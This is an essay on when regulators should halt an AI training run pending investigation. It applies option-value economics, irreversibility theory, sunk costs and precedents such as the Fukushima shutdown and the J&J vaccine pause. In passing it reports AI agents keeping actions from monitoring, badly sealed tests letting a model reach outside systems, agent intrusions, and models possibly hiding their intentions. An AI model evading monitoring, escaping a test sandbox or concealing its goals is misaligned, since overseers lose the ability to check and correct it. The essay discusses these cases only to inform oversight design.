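Logs are the most useful evidence of past acts. They can show which commands an agent ran, which computers it contacted and how much computing power a training run used. Investigators can read them as easily during a halt as before it, if nobody deletes them. Many computer systems erase old logs automatically, so an order to stop should come with an order to preserve records. A log that shows nothing wrong proves little if agents could have kept some of their actions from being monitored, as they could at OpenAI.

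Investigators can often read logs while the run continues, so collecting this evidence doesn't by itself require a halt. Learning from the logs is independent learning in Fisher and Hanemann's sense. The halt is useful because it limits the damage while investigators read, and it may free staff and computers for the search.

Investigators can use a series of stored checkpoints to find out roughly when a dangerous ability appeared, and possibly whether the developer knew about it. But a checkpoint contains only the model's weights. An agent's work in progress at the moment of the stop, including its notes and messages to other agents, may exist only in temporary memory, and cutting the power could destroy this evidence. It is therefore better to save a copy of the system's state before shutting it down, if that takes only a few minutes.

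Investigators can also interview employees during a halt, although memories fade and employees may leave or agree on a story. Interviews are particularly useful for establishing intent, which is rarely clear from logs. If a red line forbids a developer from knowingly training a model for some purpose, emails and interviews may be the only evidence of what the developer knew.

Tests on a frozen copy can show what a model is able to do. Investigators can give the copy the task that led to the suspicion, vary the instructions and repeat the test hundreds of times, which they couldn't do with a live system. A halt can therefore produce more evidence than continued use. The review of Claude Fable 5 in June took place while the model was offline.

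These tests carry some risk because they involve running the suspected model. A badly sealed test can reach outside systems, as the Claude incidents showed, and cause the breach it was meant to investigate. If investigators can't be sure the test is sealed, they have to count some of the loss against the halt, as they would for a watched run.

A halt prevents investigators from observing how a model behaves in live use. A frozen copy in a lab doesn't have competitors, people who come to depend on it, or millions of users who try things the testers never thought of. Gans's examples of classrooms and social media involve this kind of evidence. Lab tests also can't show whether a model manipulates its users over several months, because a tester can imitate a conversation but not a long relationship. Investigators can still study records of past conversations, which may be enough if the model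 was in use for a long time before the halt.

The wording of a red line therefore affects whether a halt can help. If a rule forbids training above a certain amount of computing power, investigators can check for a violation using records and equipment. A rule against models with a certain ability is somewhat harder to check, but tests on a copy can answer much of the question. A rule against models that would cause serious social harm may be impossible to apply without releasing the model, so a halt mostly delays the answer. People drafting prohibitions to work with interim halts have good reason to prefer the first two kinds.

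If the missing evidence can come only from live use, the developer can restart with a few consenting users under close supervision, and learn more slowly at a lower risk. This works if a small release can do only a little harm. If a single user could cause the whole loss, investigators shouldn't expect to learn what they need from a release of any size they could accept. The decision then depends on the threshold for a halt that reveals nothing, which is about 18% in the worked case. Above that threshold, the developer should abandon the run for good.

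## Does the prospect of learning always favour caution?

Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied planners choosing whether to go ahead. Many decisions about AI are instead about amounts, such as how much computing power to use, how many users to serve or how many tools to connect. For these decisions, the prospect of learning can be a reason to do more today.

The yes-or-no result holds because a developer that goes ahead can no longer use what it learns. In the worked case, the investigators' answer is worth 50 to a developer that has halted and nothing to one that has continued. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, define option value as the difference between what later information is worth after one choice and what it is worth after the other. Here that difference can't favour going ahead, because the information is worth nothing after going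 ahead and can't be worth less than nothing after halting. This is true whatever the planner's attitude to risk.

Fisher and Hanemann left out intermediate levels of control. They thought their results would extend to these levels with a more complex analysis, but the extension has turned out to need extra conditions.

### Choosing how much

Suppose a developer sells a model's answers in two periods and can't take back sold answers. In each period, an extra million answers brings a benefit of 10 at first, and 1 less for every million already sold in that period. There is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous, for example because criminals can use its answers to train a copy. If it is, an extra million answers does damage equal to the total number of millions sold in both periods.

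A developer that will learn nothing sells 5 million in each period, because at that point another million brings 5 and its expected damage is also 5 (half of 10).

Now suppose the developer will know the truth before the second period. It should sell 6 million today, then another 10 million later if the model is safe, or only 2 million if it is dangerous. With those later sales, a further million today brings 4, and its expected damage is also 4 (half of 8). The prospect of learning raises today's sales from 5 million to 6 million, although every sale is irreversible. The developer can sell more now because it will cut back later if the model proves dangerous.

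A rule from De Lara and Gilotte (2009), set out in De Lara's *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2018), covers this example and the worked case. The value of information after a given step today is the difference between what the decision-maker can expect with better information and with worse information. If this value falls as today's step gets larger, someone who expects better information should take a smaller step.

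The value of learning falls from 50 to 0 in the worked case but rises with past sales in the sales example. There, learning the truth is worth 4.2 to a developer that has sold nothing, 9.4 to one that has sold 5 million answers, and 10.7 to one that has sold 6 million. The more answers a developer has already sold, the more it matters whether it sells the right number later.

A smaller step may leave more options open, but De Lara (2025) proves in *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* that more options do not always make information more valuable. For example, someone choosing both a starter and a dessert in an unfamiliar restaurant has more use for information about it than someone choosing only a starter. But if they must choose either a starter or a dessert, the value of information may be higher or lower than for the person choosing only a starter. In general, one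 person always values information at least as much as another only if their decision is equivalent to the other's plus a separate decision, with the payoffs added together.

An extra option can remove most of an investigation's value. Suppose the halted developer in the worked case could resume in a restricted form that gains 95 if the run is lawful and loses nothing if it is in breach. Without the investigation, it would choose the restricted run and expect to gain 85.5. The investigation would raise that to 90, so it is now worth 4.5 instead of 50.

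### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found a condition that shows which way learning pushes a graded choice. Let $x$ be today's commitment, $y$ the later choice, and $p$ the probability of a breach after the evidence has come in. $U$ is the total payoff over both periods. Someone who has committed $x$ and then believes $p$ can expect

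$$J(x,p) = \max_y\ \{(1-p)\,U(x,y,\text{lawful}) + p\,U(x,y,\text{breach})\}$$

The marginal value of today's commitment is $\partial J/\partial x$, the worth of committing slightly more. Epstein's condition concerns how it varies with later beliefs:

- If $\partial J/\partial x$ is concave in $p$ (its graph bends downwards, like a hill), better information lowers today's best commitment or leaves it unchanged.
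- If $\partial J/\partial x$ is convex in $p$ (its graph bends upwards, like a bowl), better information raises today's best commitment or leaves it unchanged.

The reason is that better information spreads later beliefs more widely around the same average. A conclusive investigation, for example, turns a 10% suspicion into either 0 or 100%. Spreading out $p$ lowers the average of a concave function, so a commitment that was just worth making no longer is. With a convex function the average rises. (Epstein also assumes that each extra unit of commitment is worth no more than the one before. If there are more than two possibilities, $p$ becomes a list of probabilities.)

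In the sales example, the marginal value is convex in the probability of danger. Once the developer has sold 5 million answers, selling another million causes later damage of 0 if the model is certainly safe, 5 if the chance of danger is 50%, and 7.5 if it is certainly dangerous. At a 50% chance of danger, expecting to learn the truth makes a sale today look less harmful, because the expected damage is then the average of 0 and 7.5, which is 3.75 rather than 5.

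For a graded version of the worked case, suppose the developer can continue the run at any scale, with all gains and losses in proportion. It can expand the run later but can't shrink it. At a later suspicion $p$, a full-scale run is worth $100 - 600p$. If this is positive, the developer would want the full scale anyway and having committed early makes no difference. If it is negative, the developer is stuck with the loss. The later effect of committing the whole run today is therefore

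$$\min\{0,\ 100 - 600p\}$$

This is zero up to a suspicion of 16.7% and falls after that, so it is concave. At a 10% suspicion it is 0 if nobody will learn anything, and $0.1 \times (-500) = -50$ if the investigation will be conclusive. The prospect of learning therefore weakens the case for continuing by 50, the same quasi-option value as before.

But if the investigation can only move the suspicion to 5% or 15%, the effect is zero in both cases. Neither finding would make the developer want to shrink the run, so being unable to shrink it doesn't matter (in economists' terms, the constraint doesn't bind).

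Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, proves that the prospect of learning never raises the amount irreversibly committed today if today's payoff depends only on that amount and the later payoff depends only on the total committed. A unit committed today is then one that the developer doesn't have to commit later. Selling answers doesn't fit this pattern, because each period has its own customers and selling to one group doesn't replace selling to the other.

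Mäler also considers steps that can be undone at a cost. If the cost per unit is constant, the marginal value is neither concave nor convex, and learning can favour either caution or continuing. Suppose the developer in the worked case could reverse a continued run for 80. At a 10% suspicion, an uninformed developer would not pay this, but one that learns the truth has a 10% chance of paying it, for an expected cost of 8. Learning therefore weakens the case for continuing by 8. At a 40% suspicion, an uninformed developer would pay the 80, while an informed one would have a 40% chance of paying it, for an expected cost of 32. Learning then strengthens the case for continuing by 48.

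### Greenhouse gases

Economists first ran into these difficulties with pollution that accumulates. According to Gollier, Jullien and Treich's *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), Freixas and Laffont noticed in 1984 that the irreversibility effect can reverse when today's choice affects later welfare directly as well as limiting later choices. Carbon dioxide emissions do both, because they warm the planet later and these models don't allow negative emissions to offset them.

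Kolstad's *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996) and Ulph and Ulph's *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997) then showed that Epstein's conditions don't settle what to do about the climate. Ulph and Ulph found that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither condition, and they derived their own sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect. They also adapted an empirical climate model to include learning. For most parameter values, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less today, the opposite of what many economists had inferred from the 1974 papers.

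In these models, irreversibility makes the prospect of learning a reason to emit less now only if people might learn something so bad that they would want to cut emissions below zero and could not. Gollier and colleagues think this rather unlikely. They think the more realistic worry is that people who emit too much now will have to make very deep cuts later.

The same holds in the sales example. The prospect of learning can lower today's sales only if some finding would make the developer want to recall answers, and even then it may not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is five times as dangerous as before, and otherwise it is safe. If the developer learns that the model is dangerous, it will want to recall some answers and won't be able to, yet the prospect of learning still raises today's sales from 5 million to 6.7 million.

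Sales fall only if the model is dangerous in any case and has a small chance of being far more dangerous. If there is a 99% chance that it is four times as dangerous as in the original example, and a 1% chance that it is 54 times as dangerous, the prospect of learning lowers today's sales from 1 million to about 0.89 million.

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) summarizes a more realistic calculation from a 2023 study by Friedl and colleagues. In the study's calibrated model, a planner is uncertain about climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which scientists think is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C. The planner updates an estimate of it by watching temperatures, and the variance of that estimate falls by roughly a factor of ten in the first decade.

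In one model of climate policy, if climate sensitivity is moderate, learning roughly halves the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one more tonne of emissions. Learning makes very little difference if sensitivity is at the upper end of the range. It therefore mostly reduces the need for precaution, except where the danger is greatest. The result depends on how fast the planner learns, and earlier studies had found that learning would take decades or even centuries.

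### When people dislike risk

Gollier and colleagues studied how risk aversion changes the result. In their model, people consume something that may prove harmful, and the damage depends on their total consumption. Scientists will later improve their estimate of the harm. Should people consume less now because they expect better science?

The answer depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, $\gamma$, which measures how quickly an extra unit of wealth loses its value as people get richer. If $\gamma$ is 0, an extra unit is always worth the same, as the worked case assumes. For people who are twice as rich, it is worth half as much if $\gamma$ is 1 and a quarter as much if $\gamma$ is 2. When $\gamma$ is constant, better future information calls for more precaution now only if $\gamma$ is below 1. At 1 it makes no difference, and above 1 people should consume more now.

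For example, suppose better information would let people get four times as much out of whatever they preserve today. Preserving would then be more productive, but people would also be richer later, so each extra unit would matter less to them.

| Relative risk aversion | Later output of a preserved unit | Worth of each unit of output | Value of preserving one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 1/2 | 2 times as high |
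| 1 | 4 times as much | 1/4 | Unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 1/16 | 1/4 as high |

People who expect to know more later can expect to handle the danger better, which makes the risk they take today easier to bear. Gollier and colleagues call this a wealth effect. A competing precautionary effect arises because later choices will vary more when they depend on what scientists find, and prudent people respond to a more variable future by saving more today.

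For a utility function $v$, the usual measure of risk aversion is $A = -v''/v'$, and the measure of prudence is $P = -v'''/v''$. The precautionary effect is stronger when $P > 2A$. With constant relative risk aversion $\gamma$ and consumption $c$, $A = \gamma/c$ and $P = (\gamma+1)/c$, so the condition becomes $\gamma + 1 > 2\gamma$, or $\gamma < 1$. Comparing $P$ with $2A$ also works for other utility functions if the harm can take only two values, as it does for a breach in the worked case. For harms in general, Gollier and colleagues show that for any utility function outside one family, one can construct cases where the prospect of learning favours more caution and cases where it favours less.

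In a simulation of these results, the harm is either high or low with equal probability, and scientific evidence can shift those probabilities by up to 20 percentage points. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the best evidence lowers today's consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if people also can't undo past consumption. With $\gamma = 1$, evidence lowers consumption only if it is strong enough to make this irreversibility constraint bind, and otherwise has no effect. With $\gamma = 2$, the two forces oppose each other, and better evidence sometimes lowers consumption and sometimes raises it.

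Econometric estimates of $\gamma$ range from 0.1 to 100, so we can't assume it is below 1. But a short halt to one training run barely changes a society's wealth, so risk aversion matters little to that decision unless a breach could be catastrophic. Risk aversion matters much more to proposals to slow all AI development until people know more. A low $\gamma$ doesn't guarantee caution in every model. In the sales example, nobody is risk-averse, but learning still favours selling more because the damage from each answer grows with the number already sold.

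### Which halts does learning support?

The prospect of learning most strongly supports halting a discrete step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. If people can study the model just as well before publication, the chance to learn can only favour waiting.

The prospect of learning gives the weakest support for caution when the choice is a fine adjustment to an ongoing activity. A developer that serves a suspect model through its own servers can cut the number of users next week if the news is bad. Whether it should cut the number today because it expects news next week depends on details that few people could estimate, and it may be better to serve slightly more users.

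Limiting the developer to a yes-or-no decision does not ensure that the prospect of learning favours caution if the developer can still adjust later. In the sales example, a developer that could sell only 0 or 5 million today would still have more use for the information after selling 5 million than after selling none. In a yes-or-no decision, the prospect of learning reliably favours caution when going ahead leaves no later choice.

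Small adjustments can still be worthwhile, because expected harm can be a good reason to limit an activity even when the prospect of evidence isn't. If the model in the sales example were certainly safe, the developer would sell 10 million answers in each period. The chance of danger alone reduces this to 5 million, and the prospect of learning raises today's figure only to 6 million.

An official who wants to restrict an activity because evidence is coming can ask whether any likely finding would make people want to undo something they can't. If a model's users are only translating documents, the answer is probably no. If the model has access to other people's systems, a bad finding would make people wish it had done less, and they couldn't undo what it had already done. There is then a case for removing that access now, as in the narrow halts discussed earlier.

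Often nobody knows whether a step is reversible. For example, a developer may be unable to tell whether an intruder has already copied a model. Mäler shows that, under this uncertainty and with payoffs that separate as described above, the best commitment lies between the best for a reversible step and the best for an irreversible one, and falls as irreversibility becomes more likely. In the worked case, suppose there is only a 40% chance that continuing the run would make the loss impossible to avert. With a conclusive investigation, the suspicion threshold for halting rises from 2% to $10/(0.4 \times 500)$, or 5%, so a 10% suspicion still justifies a halt.

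### Caution without learning

The precautionary principle is a different argument for acting early, and it doesn't depend on the prospect of learning. According to Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A 1995 French law has a similar clause for measures at an acceptable cost.

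Quasi-option value, by contrast, is a reason to wait for specific evidence, and it disappears if no evidence will come. In the worked case, a halt that reveals nothing is worth less than continuing, so quasi-option value gives no reason to stop, though someone who invokes the precautionary principle might still want to.

One reason could be ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. Suppose experts put the chance of a breach between 5% and 25%. At the midpoint of 15%, continuing is worth $10 + 85 - 75 = 20$, so a decision-maker who relies on the average would continue. At 25%, it is worth $10 + 75 - 125 = -40$, so one who plans for the worst estimate would stop. The second decision-maker isn't waiting for anything and has no particular reason to resume later, so the stop amounts to a ban.

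Gollier and colleagues interpret the precautionary principle to mean that society should take stronger measures now when scientists can expect to learn more, and their results show that this holds only under restrictive conditions. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich list three effects that may be consistent with the principle: the irreversibility effect, the precautionary effect and ambiguity aversion. They also warn that people can misuse the principle for demagogy or protectionism. In another chapter, they conclude that the intuition behind it, that more uncertainty should lead people to preserve more flexibility, has a weak economic basis because other effects interfere.

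Gollier and colleagues also suggest a political justification: the principle protects society from decision-makers who exploit information that others lack. An AI developer usually knows far more about its models than a regulator, and could use the remaining uncertainty as an excuse to continue. A rule that uncertainty is no excuse would make that harder, whether or not an investigation is likely to find anything. But competitors could abuse the rule, so a regulator that adopts it would still need to require the minimum level of evidence discussed earlier.

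## What if the halt itself cannot be undone?

In the worked case, a developer that halts loses 10 and can then resume the run unchanged. A real halt may do lasting damage, since engineers may take other jobs, investors may lose interest, or a temporary order may stay in force for years. A halt of this kind also removes a choice, so the argument from irreversibility can count against it.

### The argument works in both directions

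Arrow and Fisher's theorem supports whichever act leaves a choice open, even if it is not the cautious one. Suppose continuing during the investigation does nothing that anyone would later want to reverse, but a halt would end the project for good. A developer that continues gains 10 and can still stop once it has the answer. Continuing is worth 10 + 40 = 50 if the investigation will be inconclusive and 10 + 90 = 100 if it will be conclusive. The quasi-option value is again 50, but now it counts in favour of continuing.

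Learning can even justify continuing a run that looks bad on average. Suppose the suspicion is 30%, and running on during the investigation loses 20 instead of gaining 10. A developer that will learn nothing should end the project at once, because the later gains and losses average −80. A developer that expects a conclusive answer should accept the loss of 20 for a 70% chance of gaining 100, which makes running on worth 50 on average.

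Usually each act loses something for good. The sunk cost of a halt is a loss that the developer doesn't recover when the activity resumes. The 10 is one such loss, and we can write $S$ for any further one. If the developer loses $S$ whatever the investigators find, a halt with a conclusive investigation is worth $90 - S$, and the suspicion threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{g + S}{L}$$

A sunk cost of 20 raises the threshold from 2% to 6%. A sunk cost of 40 raises it to 10%, which removes the case for halting in the worked example.

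A halt can also become permanent even though the run was lawful. Let $k$ be the chance of this. Halting is then worth $(1-k) \times 90$, which equals the 50 from continuing when $k$ is about 44%. The threshold is

$$p > \frac{g + kG}{L + kG}$$

This is the same as the threshold for an investigation that catches every breach but wrongly incriminates a share $k$ of lawful runs. The developer loses the lawful run whether the investigators made a mistake or nobody lifted the order.

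| What the halt loses for good, besides the 10 | Value of halting at 10% suspicion | Suspicion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 2% |
| 20 | 70 | 6% |
| 40 | 50 | 10% |
| The run, with a 10% chance | 81 | 3.9% |
| The run, with a 44% chance | 50 | 10% |
| The run, for certain | 0 | 18.3% |

Together, a sunk cost of 20 and a 25% chance that the halt becomes permanent reduce the value of halting to 47.5, so the developer should continue, although neither problem alone would be enough to rule out halting. If the investigation is less reliable, smaller losses can rule it out. For example, if the investigation detects 80% of breaches and incriminates 10% of lawful runs, either a sunk cost of 21 or a 30% chance of permanence cancels the case for halting.

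### Sunk costs against sunk benefits

Environmental economists have studied the same conflict. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, considers when a government should adopt a costly policy to cut pollution. The policy's sunk costs, such as filters at power stations, are a reason to wait for more information. The policy also prevents irreversible damage, which he calls a sunk benefit, and this is a reason to act early. A standard cost-benefit analysis ignores both. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) describes the same two opposing effects in one climate model.

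In Pindyck's models, greater uncertainty always makes it better to wait longer. Under a standard analysis of his main example, the policy is worth adopting once a ton of pollutant does \$16 of damage a year. Moderate uncertainty about future damage doubles that threshold to \$32, because adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost, while waiting a little longer only adds the pollution from that short period.

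This weakens the case for a general pause, which commits society to a lot at once. With a short halt before a developer publishes a model's weights, however, publication is the large commitment, and the halt adds only a few weeks' delay. A suspect model on the developer's own servers is closer to Pindyck's case, because each extra day of use adds only one day's harm.

Earlier, with a 10% suspicion of a breach, continuing under watch was better than halting if investigators could stop a breach before it had done a fifth of its damage. If halting has a sunk cost of $S$, that threshold rises by $S/50$. With a sunk cost of 20, watching is better unless more than 60% of the damage happens before investigators stop the breach.

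How far a policy can be reversed also matters. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) gives the example of a \$2 billion policy that would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton does \$20 of damage a year now, and after ten years this will change to \$10 or \$30, with equal chances. A standard analysis puts the net benefit of adopting the policy now at \$0.5 billion. But waiting ten years, and then adopting it only if the damage has risen, is worth \$87 million more.

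The result depends on how irreversible the pollution and the policy are. If the pollutant disappears from the environment at 1% a year instead of 2%, acting now is better by \$162 million. Acting now is also better, by \$98 million, if the government could later cancel the policy and recover 90% of its cost. Acting now and waiting are equally good if it could recover about 75%. If it could recover less than 62.5%, it would never cancel the policy, so the right to cancel would be worthless.

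A developer can strengthen the case for halting by making the halt easier to reverse. The developer can keep the team on the payroll, keep its reserved computing power and store the checkpoints. Each of these costs money, but much less than recruiting a new team.

Pindyck also describes a "good news principle". If he widens the range of future damage from \$10–30 to \$0–40, the average stays the same, but the advantage of waiting grows from \$87 million to \$506 million. Only the lower figure is responsible. If the damage turns out to be high, the government will want the policy whether or not it waited, so it can regret having acted early only if the damage turns out to be low. For a halt with a large sunk cost, the reason to hold off is likewise the chance that the run is harmless. (A worse possible breach still strengthens the case for halting, because it raises the average loss as well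 as the range.)

### When nobody knows whether the halt will last

People usually have to decide on a halt without knowing whether they will be able to reverse it. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, studied investments with this uncertainty. People should invest less at first than they would in a reversible case if they might be unable to reduce the investment later, and more if they might be unable to increase it. If they might be unable to change it at all, the best initial investment can be either higher or lower than in the reversible case.

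For AI, the first case is like expanding access to a model that may be impossible to withdraw, and the second is like shrinking a project that may never grow back. A developer in the second case has a reason to keep a small part of the work going during the halt, if that part is safe, because expanding a team of twenty is easier than rebuilding one that has disbanded.

Viscusi also found that the best achievable value is convex in the probability of irreversibility, so people gain by finding out in advance whether a step is reversible. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a halt in the worked case would become permanent. Halting is then worth 63, compared with 50 for continuing. If the developer could find out beforehand, it would halt in the 70% of cases where the halt is temporary and continue in the rest, which is worth $0.7 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 50 = 78$. So it should be willing to give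 up to 15 to find out, for example by asking the regulator to commit in writing to the conditions for resuming.

### Investors and staff who may not come back

How large are the sunk costs of an AI halt? Harris, in *Environmental Policy Making*, thinks people too often assume that a regulation is irreversible without measuring what it would permanently cost. He distinguishes costs to producers, to consumers, and to the credibility of the agency that made the decision. For example, he would want evidence that a factory that made a banned sweetener couldn't make anything else.

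AI developers' greatest fear is that a pause would end the investment boom. Investors are paying for data centres and salaries years before they expect profits. If a pause persuaded them that governments will not let the technology advance, they might withdraw, leaving developers without the money to resume when they were allowed to.

Some indirect evidence suggests that expectations are fragile. GlobalCapital's *The economy is now a huge VC bet* (2026) argues that because AI could be so consequential, even a small change in its expected timing or probability can rationally cause a large change in asset prices. But the article is not about halts, and sensitive prices can also rise quickly on good news. A fall in share prices is not in itself a loss to society, but it becomes one if useful projects lose their funding and nobody else takes them up.

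On the other side, a failure to restart seems unlikely while the reasons for wanting AI remain. A halt doesn't erase published research, and the chips remain too, though they lose value as better ones appear. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the field grew into a large industry after they settled on safety rules. Semafor's *View* holds that even if frontier development stopped today, existing capabilities could support years of growth as companies built more data centres. This is an opinion, but if it is right, much of the investment in AI could continue during a halt on training.

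A two-week stop at one developer is easier to undo than an industry-wide pause. Investors can see that it responds to a single suspicion, and staff are unlikely to change careers over it. The developer could still suffer badly if customers and engineers moved to a rival. Society would lose less than the developer, because the same people would be doing similar work elsewhere.

Developers can also make halts more expensive on purpose. Harris describes regulation as partly a game in which firms that expect a rule have a reason to invest quickly, so that the rule will cost too much by the time the agency is ready. An AI developer could likewise promise customers uninterrupted service, then cite the penalties for breaking that promise as a reason not to halt. If regulators accepted such costs without question, more developers would take them on deliberately.

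### People who die while others wait

Delaying useful AI could lead to deaths, for example by postponing a cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will otherwise die eventually, and a superintelligence might prevent that. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

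About 60 million people die each year, or about 2.3 million every two weeks. The assumption most favourable to continuing is that AI would prevent every death from the day it was ready, and that a halt would postpone that day by its full length. By a rough calculation, a two-week halt would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by more than about 0.03 percentage points. The threshold would be 0.75 points for a one-year delay and 7.5 for a ten-year delay.

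These figures count deaths rather than years of life, and they are probably too high for most interim halts. A stop at one developer rarely delays the whole field by its full length, and AI might prevent only some deaths. However, a halt may not reduce the chance of catastrophe at all, and then any delay is too long. The loss is therefore serious for a long general pause but small for a short halt that has a reasonable chance of preventing a major disaster.

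For many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to a halt in the middle of training than to one just before release.

His starting point is also disputable. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he left out the perspective of minimizing existential risk and that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. If future generations count, a catastrophe loses far more than 8 billion lives, while a short delay harms those generations very little. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another weakness of the comparison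 with surgery is that a patient consents to the operation, while most people would have no say in the development of superintelligence.

### Users, and whether they trust the product again

When a developer takes a model offline, users lose whatever they needed it for in the meantime. Many can end that loss by switching to a competing model. The loss can be permanent for someone who misses a deadline, or for a company that was using the model to fix a security flaw before attackers found it. A regulator can reduce these losses by exempting critical users, provided the suspected breach doesn't involve their use of the model.

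Users may also avoid a product after an investigation has cleared it. One comparison is the American pause of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. Health agencies recommended the pause on 13 April 2021, after six women among nearly 7 million recipients developed a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. They ended it ten days later and added a warning. By then Americans had received about 8 million doses in less than two months, but they received only about 11 million more in the following two years.

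The pause was only one reason for the vaccine's decline. A factory had production problems, demand for all the vaccines was falling by late spring, and at the end of 2021 officials began to recommend the alternatives because more clotting cases had appeared. It is hard to tell whether the pause put people off other vaccines, because vaccinations in the United States peaked in the month it happened. The clotting risk was real, so some of the lost demand was a sensible response to what the pause had revealed. Still, it took only ten days to find the answer, and use of the vaccine never recovered its earlier pace.

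An AI model may be less vulnerable than a vaccine, since a business can test whether a restored model still does its work, while a patient can't easily test a vaccine. But a developer whose competitor offers a similar model should expect some users to leave for good.

Mistaken halts could also damage trust in the regulator. Harris notes that if a health agency bans a product immediately and turns out to be wrong, people may ignore its next ban. He doubts that such costs always favour waiting. One of his examples is a writer who argued in 1953 against scaring the public about smoking and lung cancer until the evidence was certain. An agency that acts too late can lose as much credibility as one that bans a product by mistake.

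### Temporary orders that stay in force

The most serious possibility is that an interim halt becomes a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the German government ordered a three-month shutdown of the country's oldest nuclear reactors. They never returned to service, and that summer the government decided to close all the others too. Other moratoriums did end. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 lasted a year or two, and the American government resumed funding in 2017 for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, some of which it had stopped funding in 2014.

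A few cases can't establish how often halts become permanent, but they suggest what makes permanence more likely. The German reactors had strong opponents before the accident, and the shutdown gave those opponents an opportunity to make it permanent. The biologists wanted to resume their work and had the task of drafting the safety rules.

Whether a halt can be undone also depends on the test for resuming. If a developer has to prove that its model is safe, the halt may never end, because nobody knows how to prove that a capable model isn't hiding its intentions. A red line that investigators can check from records, such as a limit on computing power, avoids this problem, because the halt has no further purpose once they know whether the developer crossed it. A vague red line makes it much easier for opponents of the project to keep the halt in place.

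Some people welcome a halt because of the precedent it sets. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable* (Shapira), the host of a YouTube channel about AI risk says the government's June 2026 action was badly done but matters more as proof that a government can stop an AI model. Prakash Narayanan, another speaker on the broadcast, warns that such unstructured regulation can look selective and even vengeful, and that it makes people in the industry mistrust the government.

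Both effects seem plausible, and they make a poorly justified halt more harmful than it looks. If a developer thinks the real aim is a permanent ban, it will resist even a two-day stop. But if a regulator lifts its orders when the evidence clears a developer, everyone has reason to believe the next halt will end too. The June restrictions ended after about two weeks.

### A pause designed to be hard to lift

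Some people want a halt that is difficult to reverse. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years on training new frontier models. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained to Nautilus that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models. They would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Holliday called it a "temporary but durable stop".

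The durability comes from the hardware. According to a Mint article by three of the researchers, governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available. A country that wanted to resume frontier training would then have to build up a new stock of suitable chips, which would take a long time and be hard to hide. This would help countries trust one another, since each could see that the others could not restart quickly.

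The halt would reduce flexibility. If people learned in the third year that the danger had been exaggerated, they couldn't simply resume training. To leave some room for learning, the researchers suggest that internationally governed sites could keep training-capable chips for declared research. They also admit that the pause could fail, for instance if countries failed to count the existing chips, and that today's leading developers could become privileged monopolists.

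Suspicion of one developer can't justify a measure like this, because it would also stop many developers whom nobody suspects. Its supporters have to show that the danger is large and that nobody could maintain a more flexible agreement. Fithian and Holliday assume that the United States and China would both want to pause if each could be confident that the other had paused.

### Should lawmakers wait too?

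Opponents of regulation have used option theory to argue against regulating early. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that regulators hold a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make some investment later. They can regulate now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. If they regulate a new technology too early, they may get it wrong, so Rinehart thinks the best response to a widening gap between technology and law is often to wait.

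This reasoning is valid if a law passed now would be hard to undo, waiting would not close off other choices, and useful information would arrive in the meantime.

The first condition holds for some laws. Companies that rebuild their products to comply with a law won't recover the expense if the legislature repeals it. But a requirement to keep logs or report incidents costs much less, and a law can have an expiry date.

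The second condition can fail because a technology spreads while regulators wait. Harris recounts that in the late 1970s American car makers announced plans to convert a quarter of their passenger cars to diesel. Diesel fumes caused mutations in laboratory tests, but studies of exposed workers would take about five years. By then the industry might have invested billions of dollars in diesel engines, making strict limits too costly. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed a moderate limit straight away and considered a stricter one for later.

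Few people bought diesel cars, so the mass exposure the agency feared did not happen. This partly supports Rinehart, since some problems disappear while regulators wait. But the agency had chosen a first step that it could tighten or withdraw, and that step did much less harm than a mistaken ban would have.

Much new information has arrived since Rinehart wrote in February 2025, including the intrusions by AI agents in 2026. Anyone who still wants to wait should say what further evidence they need. Regulation can also produce information. Harris argues that small early interventions are sometimes a better investment in knowledge than research alone, because they show what a rule costs and whether it works. A reporting duty would do this for AI without stopping anything.

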